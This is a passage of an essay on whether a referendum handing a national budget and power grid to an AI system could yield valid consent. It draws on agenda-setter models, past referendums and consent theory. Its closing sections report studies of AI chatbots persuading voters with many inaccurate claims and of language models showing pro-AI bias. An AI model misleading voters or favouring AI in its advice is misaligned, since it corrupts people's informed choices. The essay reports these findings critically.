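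Lawyers also disagree about states that profit from another state's use of force. Just Security's *Negotiations at Gunpoint* (2025) argues that a minerals agreement between the United States and Ukraine could be void if Washington obtained it by exploiting Russia's invasion, because Article 52 doesn't specify who must have used the force. The essay acknowledges that some commentators read the article more narrowly. Without some limit, the broad reading would stop an invaded country from making binding agreements that it badly needs with its allies. The argument is more convincing where the essay describes the United States halting military aid it had already promised. In the planning ballot, a government that lets voters choose how to respond to a rival's threats is more like an ally, but it would be exploiting the threat if it withheld defences it already owed them until they voted yes.

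The commission also decided that a treaty obtained by force is void from the start, even if the victim later wants to keep it. The state can choose to keep the arrangement only once it is free, and doing so amounts to making a new treaty. By the same reasoning, a public that agreed to an AI-run grid under an unlawful threat should get a new vote, even if it later came to like the grid.

### Choosing the lesser evil

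A supporter of the handover could object that this focus on pressure is unfair to frightened voters, who often have good reason to be afraid and can still decide what to do about it. Suppose the rival's AI system is attacking the grid and changing its methods every few seconds, faster than any engineer can respond. Most voters would prefer that people ran every grid, but given the attack, they want their own AI system to defend the hospitals' electricity, and they vote for that.

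This is a strong objection. These voters sincerely want the system to act, so under the Authorization Principle their consent is valid as long as their government can't stop the attacks by other means. Bajaj and Tomlin would probably call their consent partially valid, but would presumably let the system defend the hospitals because there is a very good reason for it. Kiener (2022) argues more generally that two familiar principles, that some acts need valid consent and that coercion invalidates consent, can't both be true without qualification.

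But the attacks give voters a reason to let the system defend the grid, not to let it set pensions. Voters may also want it to have this authority only until the attacks stop, but the planning ballot has no end date.

Voters also have to know that the danger is real. Much of the evidence about a rival's attacks would be secret, and the government that holds it is asking for more power. If the government exaggerates the threat, voters are choosing between options they don't actually have, and even sincere consent doesn't make the handover legitimate. If it honestly misreads the intelligence, it may not be to blame, but it should still ask voters again once it discovers the mistake.

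### What assurance would change

If the race is a stag hunt, voters could escape their fear of falling behind without handing decisions to AI. Landemore and Tang think each rival needs assurance that the others are holding back, which requires a way of checking and a witness whom all sides trust. At the time of the September calls, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give independent evaluators employee-like access to their systems. Landemore and Tang regard this as a start, but doubt that evaluators engaged by the companies and applying the companies' own risk thresholds could reassure a rival company, let alone a rival government. They want a global citizens' assembly independent of both companies and governments.

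Companies' calls for everyone to slow down are weak evidence that the race is a stag hunt, because a company in a prisoner's dilemma would also want its competitors to slow down and would gain by making the same call. Letting inspectors in is better evidence, especially if a company continues to do so after a competitor has refused.

For the planning ballot, each country would need to know that people still ran the other's budget and grid. Inspectors could easily find a law that made an AI system's orders binding, but they would find it much harder to detect a control room where engineers were free to refuse the system's orders and never did. They would have to check how often engineers overruled the system, and perhaps ask them to run the grid without it for a day.

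Suppose this made the rival 90 per cent likely to hold back, up from 50 per cent. With the stag hunt's payoffs, holding back would then be worth 3.6 and racing 2.9, so people who had meant to vote yes only to keep up could safely vote no. Anyone who still voted yes would presumably want the handover for another reason, which would make the result much easier to interpret.

Assurance would not be enough if racing alone were worth 5. Even with a 90 per cent chance that the others would hold back, racing would be worth 4.7 and holding back 3.6. The countries would also need to make racing alone less attractive, for example through a treaty under which the others imposed trade penalties on any country that broke the ban. A penalty worth 2 would bring the payoff for racing alone back to 3 and turn the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt.

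If the rival refuses inspectors, voters have better reason to expect it to race, and they could sensibly vote for whatever powers they need to protect themselves. But if their own government refused the inspectors, that government is responsible for some of the uncertainty that frightens them, and it cannot honestly tell them that the rival left them no choice.

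## The options on the ballot and what happens after a no

Even if nobody threatened the voters and the rival country didn't exist, the planning ballot would give the government an unfair advantage, because voters can choose only between the government's proposed handover and a planning system that is failing. Someone who wants the AI system to run the grid but not the budget can't vote for that, so she has to pick whichever option she dislikes less.

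The agenda setter chooses the proposal that voters accept or reject, and the fallback outcome is what happens if they reject it. In *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, Romer and Rosenthal (1978) showed how a setter can use a bad fallback to win approval for more than most voters want. They were writing about American towns where officials ask residents to approve spending on schools or roads, but the model also applies to votes on granting power.

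### How a bad fallback produces a bigger yes

In a simple example, delegation runs from 0, where people make every decision about the budget and the grid, to 100, where the AI system makes them all. The median voter wants 30, so as many voters want more delegation than that as want less. Of any two options, each voter prefers the one closer to their own favourite.

If the median voter wants 30 and the fallback is 10, she will accept anything up to 50, which is as far above 30 as 10 is below it. Everyone who wants more than she does will also prefer 50 to 10, and together with her they make a majority. In general, if the median voter wants *m* and the fallback is *q*, with *q* below *m*, the setter can win approval for up to 2*m* − *q*.

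| Fallback | Largest proposal that passes when the median voter wants 30 |
|---|---|
| 30 | 30 |
| 10 | 50 |
| 0 | 60 |

Voters' preferences are the same in every row. The median voter gains nothing from the larger handovers. An outcome of 50 is as far from what she wants as 10 was, so a setter who wanted more delegation gets the whole benefit of the change.

The planning ballot proposes full handover (100), which wouldn't pass even with a fallback of 0. But a failing system can be worse for voters than any point on the scale. Romer and Rosenthal give the example of a highway department that wants to replace an old bridge. The worse the old bridge is, the more expensive a replacement voters will approve, although the best size for the new bridge doesn't depend on the state of the old one. If the old bridge is bad enough, a majority will approve a new one that is bigger than any of them wants.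 Likewise, suppose blackouts make the present system as bad for the median voter as being 70 points from her favourite, and other voters feel the same about it. Full handover will then pass even if the median voter wanted less than a third of it.

Adding a third option at 30 removes the setter's advantage, however bad the fallback is. Everyone who wants 30 or less prefers it to 50, and everyone who wants 30 or more prefers it to 10. Both groups include the median voter, so 30 beats each of the other options in a head-to-head vote.

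All this depends on strong assumptions. Only the setter can make proposals, there is one vote, and the law fixes the fallback. The setter knows what voters want and wants as much as it can get. Everyone turns out and votes for the option they prefer, and each person has one favourite level and likes other levels less the further they are from it. The formula also assumes that people dislike too much and too little equally. Romer and Rosenthal's more general result, that a worse fallback lets the setter pass a larger proposal, holds without this last assumption.

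Real setters have to guess what voters will accept, and they can guess badly. In November 2025 Ecuador's voters rejected all four proposals their leaders put to them, including one to allow foreign military bases (Labud, Koelewijn and colleagues 2026, *The World of Referendums*). But voters have to guess too, and this can help the setter. Lupia (1992) showed that uncertain voters may have to choose between the fallback and the setter's favourite policy. If they can't tell a proposal of 50 from one of 100, the setter gains little by offering 50.

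The model makes the planning ballot look better than it is in one respect, because the government runs the present planning system and so has some control over how badly that system fails.

### Oregon's school budgets

Oregon was a good place to test the model because its school districts had very different fallbacks. Each district could raise a certain amount of property tax without a local vote, based on its 1916 spending and growing by 6 per cent a year. It needed voters' approval to spend more. In many districts the fallback was too small to run the schools, and in some it was zero.

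A no vote could close the schools. Education Week (1981) reported that voters in Estacada had rejected a $2.9 million tax increase by 1,784 votes to 1,635. Staff received termination notices the next day, and the superintendent closed the schools that Friday until further notice. Voters had turned down four similar proposals in the previous year.

*If at First You Don't Succeed* (Ladha, Romer and Rosenthal, 1982) covers 111 school districts that voted on their budgets in 1971. The researchers reasoned that the threat of closure should be equally strong wherever the fallback budget was too small to keep the schools open, and weaker everywhere else. They found that districts with a fallback just below about $211 per student proposed budgets 14.3 per cent higher than districts just above that level.

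Ladha and colleagues interpret $211 as the least a district needed to stay open, but they inferred this from the pattern of proposals, not from what schools cost to run. The figure also seems low, since the average district proposed spending $957 per student. Still, the jump would be hard to explain if the fallback made no difference.

They also estimated that voters overlooked almost all of the state aid, averaging $229 per student, that their schools would get whatever the result. If voters had counted it, nearly every district's fallback would have been above the threshold. The threat therefore seems to have depended partly on a mistake that school officials had no reason to correct. In the planning ballot, a government that had already budgeted for grid repairs would likewise have no reason to tell voters about them.

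In May 1987 Oregon's voters approved a "safety net" that let a district keep raising the last amount voters had approved if a levy failed (Ballotpedia, *Oregon 1987 ballot measures*). Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal used the change to test the model again in *The twilight of the setter*. They found that from 1987 to 1990 the safety net sharply limited officials' ability to get large budgets approved by threatening voters with the fallback.

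The schools stayed open, but some had to make cuts. By late September 1987, 37 of the state's 304 districts were relying on the safety net, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Oregon tackles school-funding reform*. Hillsboro cut 50 teachers after voters rejected a levy, and La Grande ended all after-school activities. Critics called the net a "safety noose". They had a point, since last year's money buys less each year and the net made it easier for communities to refuse things their children needed. Still, a yes vote means little unless voters can refuse, and a district that wants more money can try to persuade them that it would spend the money well.

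The safety net also left officials in control of the fallback. Hillsboro started the school year without buses, two weeks before its levy vote, and parents called it blackmail. The district may simply have run out of money, but whoever manages the fallback can often choose which cuts people notice first. Similarly, the government in the planning ballot could choose which towns lose power in the month before the vote.

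### When nobody knows what a no will bring

Estacada's voters had good reason to expect that a no would close their schools, but Greek voters in July 2015 had much less basis for predicting what would follow a no. Greece's creditors had made a take-it-or-leave-it offer of further loans in return for continued austerity. Prime Minister Alexis Tsipras called a referendum on it with about a week's notice and asked people to vote no. His government said that a no would bring better terms, while the main pro-European opposition parties and several European leaders said it would force Greece out of the euro.

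Walter, Dinas and colleagues surveyed 989 people by telephone the day before the Greek referendum (*Noncooperation by Popular Vote*). About three quarters wanted to keep the euro, as did 61 per cent of those planning to vote no. A majority thought a no would lead to new negotiations, while about a quarter thought Greece would leave the euro. The researchers matched people who expected an exit with otherwise similar people who didn't, using factors such as which party they supported and what they thought of the euro. Those who expected an exit were 30 to 32 percentage points less likely to vote no.

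In the setter model's terms, these Greeks had similar favourites but different ideas of the fallback, so they voted differently on the same offer.

Some of the causation may run the other way, because a person who has already decided to vote no has a motive for believing that a no is safe. Jurado, Konstantinidis and Walter (2015) present the expectations as partisan narratives in *Why Greeks voted the way they did in the bailout referendum*, and matching can't remove differences that a survey didn't measure. The bank closures are better evidence because party loyalty didn't cause them, though it may have shaped how people understood them. A week before the vote, the European Central Bank declined to increase its emergency funding, which forced Greek banks to shut. Walter and colleagues found that the closures made voters more pessimistic about a no and substantially increased the yes vote.

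No won anyway, with 61 per cent of the vote. A week later Greece and its creditors agreed on a third bailout. Greece kept the euro but needed about €90 billion, up from estimates of €30 billion to €50 billion the month before. Neither campaign had told voters to expect a larger bailout with Greece still in the euro.

The planning ballot is similarly vague. Voters learn from it that the present system will continue after a no, but not whether the government will repair it, hire more engineers or hold another ballot in the spring. Some voters will expect years of blackouts and others a quick repair, and the side that describes its prediction more vividly may win. A warning about what happens after a no may also amount to duress, depending on what the person giving it owes the voters.

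### Adding a middle option

A ballot with only two choices also makes the result hard to interpret. Wagenaar (2021), in *Voting beyond vetoing*, points out that people who think a proposal goes too far have to vote the same way as people who think it doesn't go far enough. In Scotland's 2014 independence referendum, many voters would have preferred to stay in the United Kingdom with as much self-government as possible, but the ballot didn't offer that. In the 2016 Brexit referendum, "leave" covered everything from close ties with the European Union to almost none.

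More options are an obvious remedy, but a middle option can be on the ballot and still lose to a proposal that most voters like less. Take the choice between 10, 30 and 50 again, and suppose voters divide like this:

| First choice | Share of voters |
|---|---|
| 10, the fallback | 40% |
| 30, the middle option | 15% |
| 50, the government's proposal | 45% |

If the option with the most first choices wins, the government gets 50. Yet in head-to-head votes, 30 would beat 50 by 55 to 45 and beat 10 by 60 to 40. A run-off between the top two wouldn't help, because it would exclude 30 and voters would be back to choosing between 10 and 50. A ranked ballot that eliminates the option with the fewest first choices would also exclude 30.

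New Zealand has twice used a two-stage vote that avoids this problem. In 1992 voters said whether they wanted to change the electoral system and which of four alternatives they preferred. The next year the winning alternative beat the old system in a second vote. In 2015 voters ranked five designs for a new flag, and in 2016 they kept the old flag rather than adopt the winning design. In the example above, a first vote between 30 and 50 would choose 30, which would then beat the fallback. Voters in the second round would also know exactly what change they were voting on.

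Even with this sequence, the vote can split in the first round if there are four or five alternatives. Wagenaar notes that the winning flag design had not led on first preferences. Ranked voting is supposed to allow this, but the result shows that the counting rule can decide which option wins. The government should therefore not be able to choose the rule after seeing the polls.

### Majorities that go round in circles

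Sometimes no option beats all the others. Romer and Rosenthal show that this can happen even when everyone's views about the new options fit neatly on a scale, because the old arrangement may not belong on it. Imagine that the planning ballot offers the present system, an AI system that runs only the grid, and one that also decides public investment. The voters fall into three equal groups:

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
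|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | Grid only | Present system | Grid and investment |
| Moderate | Grid and investment | Grid only | Present system |
| All or nothing | Present system | Grid and investment | Grid only |

The third group most wants a full handover, which isn't on this ballot. They think dividing control between people and an AI system is dangerous, so they would rather leave everything to people than split it. If control has to be divided, they want the system to have as much of it as possible.

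The grid-only option beats the present system, grid and investment beats grid-only, and the present system beats grid and investment, each by two groups to one. If the country votes on two options first and then puts the winner against the third, whichever option comes last will win. A government that knew this could get any of the three results by choosing the order, even though the majority would decide every vote.

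Take-it-or-leave-it votes always produce a decision, which Romer and Rosenthal count as an advantage, but in the planning ballot that decision would be largely the government's. It would be better to have voters rank all the options once, use the rankings to compare every pair, and set a rule in advance for what happens if majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Keeping the present system would be a reasonable rule for a handover, because in such a cycle no form of handover would have beaten every alternative.

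### Who writes the options

A third option doesn't help much if the same setter writes it. A government that wants 100 could offer 95 as the compromise. Wagenaar sorts multi-option referendums by how they start and who writes the options, and finds six main patterns:

| Who writes the options | Example |
|---|---|
| A citizens' campaign, then parliament in reply | Switzerland, 2000 |
| Rival citizens' campaigns | Uruguay, 1958 |
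| The legislature, then citizens in reply | Canton of Bern, 2011 |
| Political parties | Sweden, 1980 |
| Experts | New Zealand, 1992 |
| The public suggests options and others narrow them down | New Zealand, 2015 |

In the Swiss case, campaigners collected 114,824 valid signatures for a levy on non-renewable energy, with at least half the money going to solar power. The Swiss government thought the focus on solar power was too narrow and advised parliament to reject the proposal without offering an alternative. Parliament drew up an alternative anyway, a levy to support renewable energy in general. Both proposals were on the ballot, and voters rejected both.

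The Bern arrangement, which lets citizens answer the legislature's proposal with their own, seems the best fit for a handover. The government would write its proposal, and opponents who collected enough signatures could put a more limited one beside it. People who want less delegation have the most to gain from breaking the setter's monopoly, though Romer and Rosenthal warn that organising them can be expensive. A government might also get round the rule. In Bern, a political majority can write both the main proposal and an alternative, and critics say it has used this power to keep a citizens' counter-proposal off the ballot.

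Experts could also write the options, as in New Zealand, but those who know most about AI planning systems will often be people who build them or want them used. Their proposals might be sensible and still all fall in the upper half of the scale.

### Asking again after a no

A setter who loses can try again. All of the 111 Oregon districts in the 1971 study eventually passed a budget, but 42 of them needed more than one vote:

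| Vote | Districts voting | Districts passing a budget |
|---|---|---|
| First | 111 | 69 |
| Second | 42 | 25 |
| Third | 17 | 13 |
| Fourth | 4 | 4 |

One defence of repeat votes is that a no makes officials return with a better offer, but they do not always do so. Education Week's *Grades Are Skewed* (1984) quotes a state official who said, after voters had approved only 15 of 105 levies, that residents tended to vote no the first time, which forced districts to trim their budgets. Of the 42 districts that held a second vote in 1971, 16 proposed the same budget again, three asked for slightly more, and only ten cut their proposal by more than 2 per cent.

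Something other than the offer must have changed in many of these districts. Ladha and colleagues suggest that more people voted, and perhaps that more of them were supporters. They cite a Michigan district where an identical budget passed at the second attempt because more women with school-age children turned out. That's hard to object to, since higher turnout usually makes a vote more representative. But in some Oregon districts the number of no votes fell even as turnout rose, which may mean that people gave in because the fallback, closure, was getting nearer.

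Repeating a vote also helps the setter through chance alone. If the mix of people who turn out varies so that a proposal has a 30 per cent chance of passing in any one vote, it has a 76 per cent chance of passing at least once in four votes.

The best-known repeat vote is Ireland's on the Lisbon Treaty, which reformed the European Union's institutions. Voters rejected it in June 2008 with 53 per cent against, then approved it in October 2009 with 67 per cent in favour. Critics complained that the government had asked the same question until it got the answer it wanted. The government's defenders replied that the terms had changed. The treaty's text was the same, but other governments had agreed that Ireland would keep its own member of the European Commission, and had given guarantees on tax, military neutrality and abortion.

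The defence is fair but incomplete. Voters care about what a yes will bring, and a binding promise can change that without changing the treaty's text. But Ireland had also fallen into a severe recession between the two votes, which made any quarrel with the rest of the European Union look riskier. If people switched for this reason, they did so because the alternative to the treaty had got worse, which doesn't answer their original objections to it.

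Switzerland's two votes on electronic identity are easier to defend. In 2021 voters rejected a scheme that would have left essential services to private companies. Four years later the government proposed a system run mostly by the state, and Labud and colleagues report that it passed with about 50.4 per cent. The margin was tiny, but the second vote was on a new proposal that dealt with a main complaint about the first.

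A government that lost the planning ballot could fairly ask again if it had changed the proposal to meet voters' objections or had new evidence about how well the system works. It shouldn't be able to bring back the same proposal after another winter of neglecting the grid. However good the terms, a government can ask again the year after a no, but voters who say yes with no end date may never get another chance to say no.

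### Three safeguards for a handover ballot

In the setter model, any one of three changes would bring the result down to 30, the level the median voter wants. If the fallback is 30, nothing larger can pass. If the ballot includes 30 and the count compares every pair of options, 30 wins. And if the setter gains nothing from a larger handover and wants to offer what the median voter prefers, it will propose 30.

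Outside the model, each of these can fail. Voters can misjudge the fallback, as they apparently did in Oregon. A middle option can lose because of a bad counting rule, and an impartial setter can be wrong about what people want. A ballot on something as serious as handing over a national budget should therefore have all three.

A tolerable fallback doesn't have to be pleasant. A promise from the government won't end blackouts, but before the vote the government can pass a law that sets out and funds the repairs it will make if people vote no. The fallback also shouldn't include a handover that nobody has approved. If ministers had already moved the country to 50 by decree, a no would leave it at 50, and a government that wanted more delegation would have no reason to offer the 30 that most people would prefer.

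The middle option has to be a workable plan that people want, such as letting the AI system run the grid while engineers can still overrule it. Its supporters should write it, because they are the ones who will notice if the details make it unworkable.

It is harder to find someone to set the options who doesn't gain from the result. Guinea shows how badly a vote can go when the setter does gain. In 2025 its military rulers put forward a constitution that strengthened the presidency and made later changes very difficult. Labud and colleagues report an official yes vote of 89 per cent, after a campaign with severe restrictions on the media. The coup leader, who had promised not to run for president, then ran and won. The government in the planning ballot is nothing like a junta, but it too would write the terms of its own new power, and the company paying for the yes campaign would be selling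 the system.

Good intentions wouldn't solve this problem. Romer and Rosenthal's typical setter is a school superintendent who may sincerely believe that the community needs better schools. They add that the people who run for a school board may be the ones who care most about spending. An independent commission on AI planning could attract enthusiasts in the same way, so it would be wise to bar anyone with a financial interest from serving and still let opponents add their own option to the ballot.

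An end date for the handover would help too, but only if the fallback is still tolerable when that date comes. Romer and Rosenthal noticed this problem in proposals to make American government programmes expire every few years unless Congress renewed them. The aim was to cut waste, but they thought expiry could strengthen the agencies, because nobody wants national defence to drop to zero. An AI system's authority over the grid could expire after ten years and leave voters no freer if nobody else knew how to run the grid by then. The government could even ask for more at each renewal, as the table of fallbacks predicts. To prevent this, engineers would have to keep running parts of the grid themselves throughout the ten years, and voters should know the cost of that before the first ballot.

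## Question wording, campaigns and what voters understand

Even if the government told every household what it would cost to keep human engineers in practice, many people would still vote without having taken the information in. It isn't obvious that a yes vote from them would be consent.

Clinical researchers have the same problem. Millum and Bromwich, in *Informed Consent*, cite a survey of American cancer patients who had joined trials of new treatments. Twenty-nine per cent wrongly believed that their trial's treatment was already known to be the best for their cancer, and another 40 per cent were unsure. The main codes of research ethics require volunteers to understand everything researchers must disclose. By that standard, a lot of medical research goes ahead without valid consent.

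### Disclosure and understanding

Millum and Bromwich reject that standard because they think disclosure and understanding serve different purposes. Disclosure stops the person seeking consent from controlling the decision by choosing what the other person gets to know. In their example, a researcher knows of two risks of a drug, describes both, and adds that there may be others. A third risk exists, but nobody has discovered it, and a volunteer who takes the drug has validly consented. In a second version, the researcher uses the same words but knowingly withholds the third risk, and the consent is invalid. The volunteer understands the same facts in both versions, so understanding can't explain why only the first consent is valid.

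On this view, the person asking for consent must disclose a fact if she knows it, has reason to think it matters to the decision, and judges that the other person would reasonably expect to hear it. She must also use words the other person can understand. Explaining the risks in English to someone she knows speaks only Spanish is no better than hiding them.

The understanding requirement is much lighter. People must know that someone is asking for their consent, how to give or refuse it, and what they would be consenting to. You can consent to lend a friend your car without knowing why she wants it, but not if you think she is asking for your bicycle. In the planning ballot, a voter who believes the AI system would only advise parliament hasn't agreed to a handover, but one who knows that its budget would take effect without a parliamentary vote may have agreed, even if she doesn't know how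 it forecasts tax revenue.

In *Lies, Control, and Consent*, Bromwich and Millum (2018) apply the same idea to an example of Dougherty's. Candace asks to store some antique skis in Courtney's basement, and Courtney agrees. Neither knows that the skis once belonged to Stalin, and Courtney would have refused if she had known. Bromwich and Millum think her consent is valid, because Candace knew no more than she did and couldn't have controlled her decision. Similarly, if the AI system has a flaw that nobody knew about, voters may want to change their minds later, but nobody has cheated them. But if the company had found in testing that the system cut off poor districts first, and had left this out of its leaflets, it couldn't rely on the votes of people who would otherwise have said no.

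In *Informed Consent, Disclosure, and Understanding*, Dougherty thinks valid consent takes more knowledge than this. In Dougherty's example, a medic finds a refugee trapped in a shelter that mortar fire has partly destroyed. If the medic moves the refugee, there is a 50 per cent risk of paralysis. Engineers could move the refugee safely, but there is a 10 per cent chance that the shelter will collapse before they arrive. The medic and the refugee share no language, so the medic can only offer the move by gesture, and the refugee gives a thumbs-up. The medic has disclosed everything possible, and the refugee understands the basic act. Dougherty still denies that the consent is valid, because the refugee doesn't know about the risk of paralysis or the safer alternative.

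A thumbs-down, however, might make it harder to justify moving the refugee. Dougherty concludes that refusing takes less knowledge than consenting. This matters in referendums, where each side often accuses the other's voters of ignorance. People who vote yes without reading anything may not have given their permission, even though people who vote no without reading anything have still withheld theirs.

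For Dougherty, how much people need to know to consent depends on the decision, just as people should be more sober to get a tattoo than to ride a roller coaster. Giving AI control of a national budget with no end date is more like getting a tattoo, so voters should know the main risks and alternatives as well as what they are voting on.

### How much each voter has to know

Voters need to understand the facts that define the proposal, including who would decide, whether engineers could refuse an order, and how long the arrangement would last. Voters who get these wrong have agreed to something else. For many of the facts that bear on whether the proposal is wise, they can rely on people they trust. Consent can't depend on the electorate understanding AI planning systems in technical detail, because no electorate could, and requiring that level of understanding would invalidate every referendum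 ever held.

Suppose yes wins by 54 per cent to 46, but a survey finds that 15 of those 54 percentage points came from voters who thought parliament could still amend the system's budgets. It would be hard to call this result public consent, because only 39 per cent of voters knowingly agreed to the handover, while 46 per cent refused it. Some of the no voters were surely confused too, but if Dougherty is right, their refusal still counts.

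Officials shouldn't throw out votes because a later survey finds that voters misunderstood, since that would let whoever ran the survey overturn the result. They should look for misunderstandings before the vote, while they can still rewrite the leaflet.

For the other facts, most people use cues, such as an endorsement from a party or a union. A nurse who follows the recommendation of the grid engineers' union may choose better than one who spends an evening with the technical annex. Few people would open the annex anyway. When researchers gave Americans a clearly visible link to the full text of some ballot measures in 2012, only 6 per cent clicked on it.

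Beach, Fenger and Senninger explain in *Campaigns do matter* (2025) that cues help voters when their own attitudes match those of the politicians they follow, but that referendum issues often cut across party lines. The AP-NORC poll suggested that AI is such an issue, at least in the United States. The value of a cue also depends on how much the person giving it knows. A patient can rely on an oncologist who has treated hundreds of similar cases, but no expert has watched an AI system set a country's budget for ten years.

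### How much the wording matters

A framing effect is a change in people's answers caused by how a choice is described rather than by its content. In *Status Quo Bias in Ballot Wording*, Barber, Gordon and colleagues tested whether wording can exploit people's preference for whatever already exists. They randomly gave survey respondents different wordings of ballot measures on five policies affecting minority rights. The wording changed support by 5 to 8 percentage points and affected the least informed people most. A much smaller effect could have reversed Switzerland's second vote on electronic identity.

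People who answer a survey haven't just been through a campaign, though. In 2010 researchers showed about 6,100 Americans measures on same-sex marriage and public funding for abortion, again varying the wording at random. The wording changed how people said they would vote, but much less among those who also saw endorsements from prominent interest groups. Wording should therefore matter most when voters first learn of a proposal from the ballot paper.

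The evidence from real referendums is harder to interpret. An article in ANU Reporter describes a preliminary analysis of 150 constitutional referendums since 1970, in which words such as "agree" or "approve" improved the chances of success by up to 4 per cent. Earlier research by the same author linked each extra word in the question to a 0.1 per cent higher risk of a no vote. The article subtracts one figure from the other to assess the 29-word question in Australia's referendum on an Indigenous Voice to Parliament. But complicated proposals tend to need long questions, and people may vote against the proposals because they are complicated, so shortening the question wouldn't necessarily win votes.

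A ballot question can be fair even if it gives voters very little information. In 1998 Northern Ireland's voters decided on an agreement that the ballot identified only as the one in "Command Paper 3883". According to ANU Reporter, they knew that this was the Belfast peace agreement. By contrast, Chile's military government asked voters in 1978 whether they supported President Pinochet "in his defence of Chile's dignity", which meant that anyone who opposed him also had to vote against Chile's dignity.

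In 2015 the UK Electoral Commission, which tests referendum questions, found a milder problem with the government's draft question on EU membership. The draft asked whether the United Kingdom should remain a member of the European Union, with "yes" and "no" as the answers. The commission tested it on members of the public and was concerned that it mentioned only one of the two outcomes, which could make it seem biased. It recommended asking whether the country should remain or leave, with those as the answers. Parliament adopted the change.

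The same remedy would suit the planning ballot. Voters need to know what the present system is, so it's fair to describe it, even if the description moves some votes. The ballot should describe the handover just as plainly. Officials could also list the present system first on a random half of the ballot papers and the AI system first on the rest, then measure whether the order made a difference. If the AI system won on one version and lost on the other, the country wouldn't have a clear answer.

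### What a campaign did in Denmark

If wording and slogans sway people mainly when a subject is new to them, a good campaign should make voters harder to sway. Beach and colleagues tested this during Denmark's referendum on its opt-out from the European Union's defence policy, held on 1 June 2022. After Russia invaded Ukraine that February, most Danish parties had agreed to ask voters to abolish the opt-out.

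The researchers ran the same experiment twice, with 3,295 people in late April and a separate but similar sample of 3,254 in the last twelve days of May. Some people read one of four short arguments before saying how they would vote, and a control group read none. Two arguments were for yes and two for no, and on each side one was framed as a promise of gains and the other as a warning of losses.

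| Argument | Change in support for yes, late April | Change in support for yes, late May |
|---|---|---|
| Yes side's warning about keeping the opt-out | +5.7 points | No significant effect |
| No side's warning about abolishing it | −4.7 points | No significant effect |
| Either side's promise of gains | No significant effect | No significant effect |

The April effects were uncertain. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the yes side's warning ran from 0.3 to 11.2 points, and the interval for the no side's warning included zero.

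In May, the no side's warning that Denmark might end up in a common EU army backfired among more educated people, raising their support for yes by 11.3 points. Experts had widely rejected the idea during the campaign, and Beach and colleagues think these voters concluded that a side with such a bad argument must be wrong. The researchers used education as a stand-in for knowledge because two of their three knowledge questions were so technical that only specialists were likely to know the answers.

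The campaign probably helped, but the evidence is weaker than the table makes it look. The researchers designed each wave to detect effects of about 5.5 points, so they could easily have missed a three-point effect. When they compared the waves directly, they found a significant change only for the no side's warning.

People who have made up their minds are also hard to persuade, whether or not they understand the proposal. In a separate panel survey, the share of people who felt they knew enough to choose rose from 45 per cent in April to 67 per cent after the vote. Their votes came to match their general attitude to the EU more closely. Voting this way is better than following the last slogan they heard, but someone can do it while knowing almost nothing about the proposal.

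The study doesn't show how long a campaign should be, because it didn't compare campaigns of different lengths. The two waves were about four weeks apart, and serious debate began only in May. At best, this shows that a month of intense argument can be enough for voters who already have a view on the broader issue. Danes had voted on EU questions many times before, but hardly anyone has a settled view on whether an AI system should set pensions. The planning ballot would need several months at least, and the week or so that Greek voters had in 2015 would be far too short.

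More time won't help if voters hear only one side. Beach and colleagues expect campaigns to protect voters only where coverage is plentiful and includes both sides. In the planning ballot, the company pays for the yes campaign, so the no campaign would need comparable public funding. An independent commission could also repeat the Danish experiment every month and publish the results. If a single warning still swayed 5% of voters a week before polling day, many voters would not be ready to decide.

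### Chatbots as campaigners

Voters in the planning ballot could also discuss it with a chatbot, which, unlike a leaflet, can answer their particular doubts. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 19 AI models try to persuade 76,977 British adults on 707 political issues. On average, a conversation moved people 9.4 points towards the model's position on a 100-point scale of agreement. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move them 15.9 points. A month after the conversation, 36 to 42 per cent of the original effect remained.

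These figures measure how strongly people agreed, not how many would have voted differently. Someone who moves from 20 to 30 still disagrees.

The models persuaded people mostly by giving them a lot of information, and tailoring the argument to the individual added less than a point. The most persuasive setups made about 22 checkable claims in a conversation, compared with an average of fewer than six. But nearly 30 per cent of those claims were inaccurate, compared with 16 per cent on average. The false claims don't seem to be why people were persuaded, because a model that the researchers told to make things up was no more persuasive. Perhaps models become less accurate when they have to produce so many claims. A voter who had talked to one of these chatbots would still have heard six or seven false claims and had no easy way to identify them.

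Referendums may be especially open to persuasion by chatbots. In another 2025 study, according to Smithsonian magazine, chatbots moved American voters by about two to four points when arguing for the presidential candidate those voters opposed. The average shift was about ten points in Canada and Poland, and 10 to 14 points on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelics. Scientific American reports that the Massachusetts experiment had about 500 participants and produced the largest shift. A plausible explanation is that people are loyal to candidates but not to a position on psychedelics, and even fewer people will have firm loyalties about AI planning.

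Human campaigners may struggle to match AI at persuasion. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) set AI against 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had three weeks' notice and could win cash prizes, but AI still moved people 4.6 points further. When the researchers limited AI to human typing speed and message length, it only tied with debaters who had practised against it. Its advantage therefore seems to come from how much it can say in the time available.

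AI can also get people to act. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports that a conversation with AI raised the share of people who signed a real petition by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. The approaches that changed opinions most weren't the ones that produced most signatures, and the effect on signing was concentrated among people who already sympathised. A campaign could therefore use one chatbot to win over doubters and another to get its supporters to the polls. Voting takes more effort than signing a petition, though, and the researchers paid people to take part, whereas many voters would close a campaign's chatbot immediately.

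A yes can still be valid when a chatbot helped to produce it. If a doctor uses true and relevant facts to persuade a reluctant patient to have an operation, the patient's consent is better informed than before. The problem is false claims, and a company that sets up its chatbot to be as persuasive as possible now has good reason to expect many of them, so it can't dismiss them as bad luck. Millum and Bromwich make a similar point about researchers who keep using explanations that they know people misunderstand.

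### Asking AI about AI

Voters may avoid the campaign's chatbot and ask the ordinary one on their phone, which nobody has told to persuade them. But the ordinary chatbot is the same kind of system as the one that would gain power, and the same company may have built both.

Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026), in *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, found that models asked for advice on investments, studies, careers and start-ups included AI in most of their lists, and usually ranked it first when they did. In another test, replacing an ordinary job title with an AI-related one, with every other detail unchanged, raised the models' salary estimates by about 10 per cent. This bias may not extend to questions about AI government, but someone should test for it before a vote on the subject.

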